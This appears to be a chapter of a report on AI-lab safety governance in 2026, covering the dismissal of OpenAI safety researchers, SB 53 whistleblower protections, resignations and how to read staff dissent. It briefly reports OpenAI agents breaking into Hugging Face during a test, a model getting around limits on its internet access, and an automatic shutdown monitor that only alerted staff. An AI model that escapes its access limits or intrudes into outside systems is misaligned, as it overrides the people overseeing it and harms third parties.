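The earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner more closely resembles the ones that followed in October. OpenAI fired him from its Superalignment team in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers months before, but that the company told him he would only have received a warning if he hadn't also sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

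### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety there. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and had broken "the trust essential to our work".

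A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about Astra to the press and explained what each of them had done. In separate posts, which NPR collected in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they gave the reasons OpenAI had offered them.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
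|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI asked to investigate the incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they stood |
| **Balesni** | Tests of alignment, and an effort across companies to keep models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
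| **Wang** | Manager in the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes |

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired safety researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't describe the violations. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

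Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked. In those conditions, someone can break a rule in good faith and a manager can honestly consider it a serious breach. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to keep the details private, and some may be too sensitive to describe.

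Achiam, who had left the company by then, thought it had said too little. He had led OpenAI's mission alignment team before becoming its chief futurist, according to Platformer. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. That is a fair request, and OpenAI could have met part of it without publishing anything. Korbak said he got no details and nothing in writing. If OpenAI had sent each of the three a written explanation, with a copy to the board's safety committee, someone with authority could have compared the two versions.

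Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they have the same effect on the people who stay. Suppose one of Heron's testers sends an outside biologist the model's answers to grade. The company dismisses the tester for "mishandling information" and explains nothing further. The other testers don't know whether the mistake was sending the answers, sending them unencrypted or something else. The cautious ones stop writing to biologists. If the company explained that the tester had also sent an unreleased training method, the others would know what to avoid and could keep consulting biologists.

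OpenAI's side also has a good argument. Engineers will show safety staff unfinished work only if they trust those staff not to pass it on. If a company ignored leaks, its product teams might become as guarded as they would be under a hostile reviewer. OpenAI's statement that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust" fits this argument, as does the letter's request for clear rules on working with outsiders, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

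OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which also included keeping Altman's 12 September promise to embed outside auditors in the company. If METR's access shrinks over the coming months, the researchers' suspicion that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext will look much better founded.

These three were arguing about whom they could talk to, so a veto over launches would not have helped them. They also wrote in their letter that they were proud of the company and wanted safety staff to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with the view of safety staff as the opposition. Staff who want to collaborate can still fall out badly with their employer when nobody has settled how far the collaboration extends.

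### Legal protection under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for the report.

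The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

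Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. At Heron's developer, a tester could therefore get the biology result to the directors even if the product chief had cut it down to two sentences. But a quarterly update could easily arrive after a launch that was three weeks away.

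This section of the law leaves large gaps. It protects the tester, but it may not protect the engineer who notices something odd in Heron's answers, because assessing risk isn't the engineer's job. Beiermeister's objections to adult mode probably concerned a kind of harm that the section doesn't cover. It also doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom staff can safely report, so it wouldn't protect conversations like Korbak's merely because they were about safety. Other employment laws might help in such cases, but an employee would need a lawyer to find out.

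### The resignations of David Robinson and Jacob Coxon

Two days after news of the dismissals broke, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit OpenAI's safety team, where he led work on transparency. 爱范儿 reported that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices. But he wrote that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and failing to take enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

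Robinson thought Silicon Valley's extreme confidence was a bigger problem than any missing rule. He argued that this confidence makes the industry successful, but that dangerous technology calls for humility. OpenAI prefers to release a model, then find and fix its faults. Robinson thought this approach guarantees regular failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. OpenAI had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but another model still got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed the monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

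In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson never met a colleague who had worked on safety in aviation or nuclear power, or on risk control in finance. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

Robinson's opinion carries some weight because he wrote the rules he now considers insufficient, and people usually have a reason to defend their own work. The failed shutdown also supports his view, since OpenAI had the right safeguard and it didn't work. However, "culture" can become a name for whatever is left once the rules have failed, and nobody can audit that. Robinson's remedies are more concrete than his diagnosis. A company can hire people from nuclear plants and test its automatic shutdown every week. The US Navy changed its submarine culture largely through requirements, audits and annual training.

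OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra earlier that week, which suggests that it doesn't always rush to launch.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned a month earlier, in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

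Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Few companies have senior employees who would publicly agree with a colleague who had just resigned in protest. His reply suggests that people can disagree with Anthropic openly, at least if they are as senior as Hubinger, but it is much less reassuring about the danger itself.

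Hubinger's reply also makes resignations harder to interpret. He and Coxon seem to have had similar fears, but only one of them left Anthropic, so a count of departures would miss the other.

### Staff and executives in November 2026

By November the disagreement had spread to many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic, who no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers would find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared executives would put profit first.

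Two dozen people can be enough to show that a debate is happening, but not how many employees are on each side. Mills also reported on the two companies together, so it isn't clear whether staff at one company trusted their leaders more than staff at the other did.

The executives had heard the warnings. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written an essay on slowing down. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised not to speed up training or launches until he was confident enough in their safety, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). So bad news seems to reach the top of both companies, and staff worry about what executives will do about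 it, as supporters of a veto always have.

OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If companies keep their strongest models internal, a safety team that can veto only public launches has no say over the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before any meeting about launching them.

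Anthropic has also grown quickly and now has more than 5,000 staff. It had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two people familiar with the company who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Its president, Daniela Amodei, called that culture "safety-first" on the day of the listing. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its aim of building AI that puts "safety and humans at the center".

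Even a sincere company would find this difficult. If its staff doubles every year, at any time half have been there for less than a year and three quarters for less than two. Most employees would know the founders' concerns only from a training session or a speech. Nolan also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Adler did not claim to be describing how Anthropic treats a tester who reports bad news.

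### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

Robinson liked his colleagues but thought their company was careless. The AI safety researcher Vojta Kovařík explains how both can be true in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. He argues that a company that cared only about money would regard bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, because it would lose everything in either case. Such a company might have to choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If it values its market share in proportion, its expected loss is 10% with the first option and 20% with the second. It would therefore risk destroying the world, even if every employee preferred the safer option.

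Kovařík thinks this can happen through hiring, without anyone planning it. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten candidates put it at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24%. Their average estimate is exactly right. But if only people who think the risk is below 5% want to join, or seem to fit in, the company hires the first three, whose average estimate is 2.3%. All three would sincerely call the gamble acceptable in an anonymous survey.

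Dissenters also face a coordination problem. If a tester refuses to work on Heron's launch, the company may replace them with somebody who will, so the tester loses a job and the launch still goes ahead. Unless the testers can act together, each has a reason to comply. Kovařík adds that refusing still hurts the company, which loses time and gets a less skilled replacement, and he encourages people to refuse. OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they could act together, although they did it to bring back their chief executive.

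His third mechanism is dividing up information so that no team knows enough to see the whole danger. He also mentions promotions, budgets and the duty to shareholders. He presents all of these mechanisms as possibilities and says he doesn't know how much each matters in real AI companies.

Some time before the 2026 dismissals, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied that he thought selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who do join often leave from stress. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues didn't take the risk of extinction from AGI seriously. He thought that dividing information between teams explained little, because teams in big companies don't talk to each other anyway, and people who are worried don't usually become so by learning a secret.

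He also thought that people seldom lost their jobs for caring about such risks. Aschenbrenner's was the only arguable case he knew of, and its circumstances were complicated. Most others who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Staff won promotions and resources for work that was obviously useful to the company, so alignment researchers did much better if their work also improved the model or prevented an embarrassing failure. The ethics staff who looked for business reasons to support their recommendations had learned the same thing.

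Another commenter suggested that many employees know their company is doing something risky but still think the world is better off if the company survives, because a rival would be worse. This could be a good reason to stay, but people at several rival companies believe the same about their own employers, and most of them must be wrong.

These replies are one insider's guesses and some readers' comments, and Kovařík warns that his kind of theory is hard to refute, because someone who finds no sign of biased hiring can always say that the real bias is more subtle. Still, the argument helps to show that a veto would solve the coordination problem, since a single refusal would be enough and nobody could get around it by finding a more willing tester. It wouldn't solve the hiring problem, because if everyone at Heron's developer thinks the risk is 2%, so will the person with the veto, unless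 the board recruits that person from outside.

### Interpreting departures and silence

Few figures exist on how long staff stay at AI companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its new staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures cover all employees and don't separate people who left for a better offer from those who left in protest. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, but he was counting from outside the company and had to decide who belonged to the group.

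A departure from one company may be a gain for another. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued the same kind of research. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to run Preparedness at OpenAI. The public loses more when skilled people give up the work altogether, but the retention figures don't separate them from people who move to another company.

People who resign publicly are also an unusual group. They are more worried, more confident or better writers than those who leave quietly, and journalists look for them. Many are also rich. 爱范儿 reported that when Robinson's essay appeared, some readers proposed that anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they held and sold. Others replied that people without money can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make someone wrong.

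Both groups had a point. Wealth affects when people speak more than whether they are right. An unhappy researcher may wait until the shares are worth selling, so a wave of resignations can follow a share sale even if nothing about the company's safety has changed. Employees often have to wait several months to sell after a stock market listing. If many of Anthropic's safety staff leave in 2027, the end of such a wait could be one reason. Coxon's case is different because he gave up his equity. Kokotajlo was also prepared to lose most of what his family had. People don't usually do that for publicity, so it shows that they were sincere, though not that they were right.

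Silence is at least as hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff. At the first, eight are seriously worried about a launch and half of them object. At the second, 40 are worried, but only one in ten of them dares to object. Each chief executive hears four objections. Edmondson found the same difficulty with error reports in hospitals. A company can get past it only by surveying staff anonymously about what they thought and whether they said it.

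AI companies have published little of this kind, but open letters are a partial substitute. In June 2024, four current OpenAI employees anonymously signed a public letter asking for the right to warn people about AI risks. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Staff had apparently become much more willing to express doubts, perhaps because their leaders had begun to express similar ones. The dismissals came about three months after the petition, and a similar letter now would help show whether they have frightened staff.

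A better measure, suggested by a reader of Kovařík's essay, is how many employees who have seriously disagreed with their company's direction are still on the same team two years later. Heron's developer could use its own records to compare people who objected to a launch with colleagues of similar rank and performance who didn't. If only 50% of the objectors were still on their teams, compared with 80% of the others, the directors would have a reason to investigate, though some objectors would have left because they disagreed and not because anyone had punished them.

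Nobody has compared AI companies that differ only in whether they treat safety staff as opponents or partners. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in their founders, investors, products and job applicants, so differences in their retention can't be attributed to how they treat safety staff. A company with several product divisions could learn more by giving testers in one division the power to stop a launch and testers in another only the right to be heard. It could then check how many of the problems in the training logs the engineers had told each group about.
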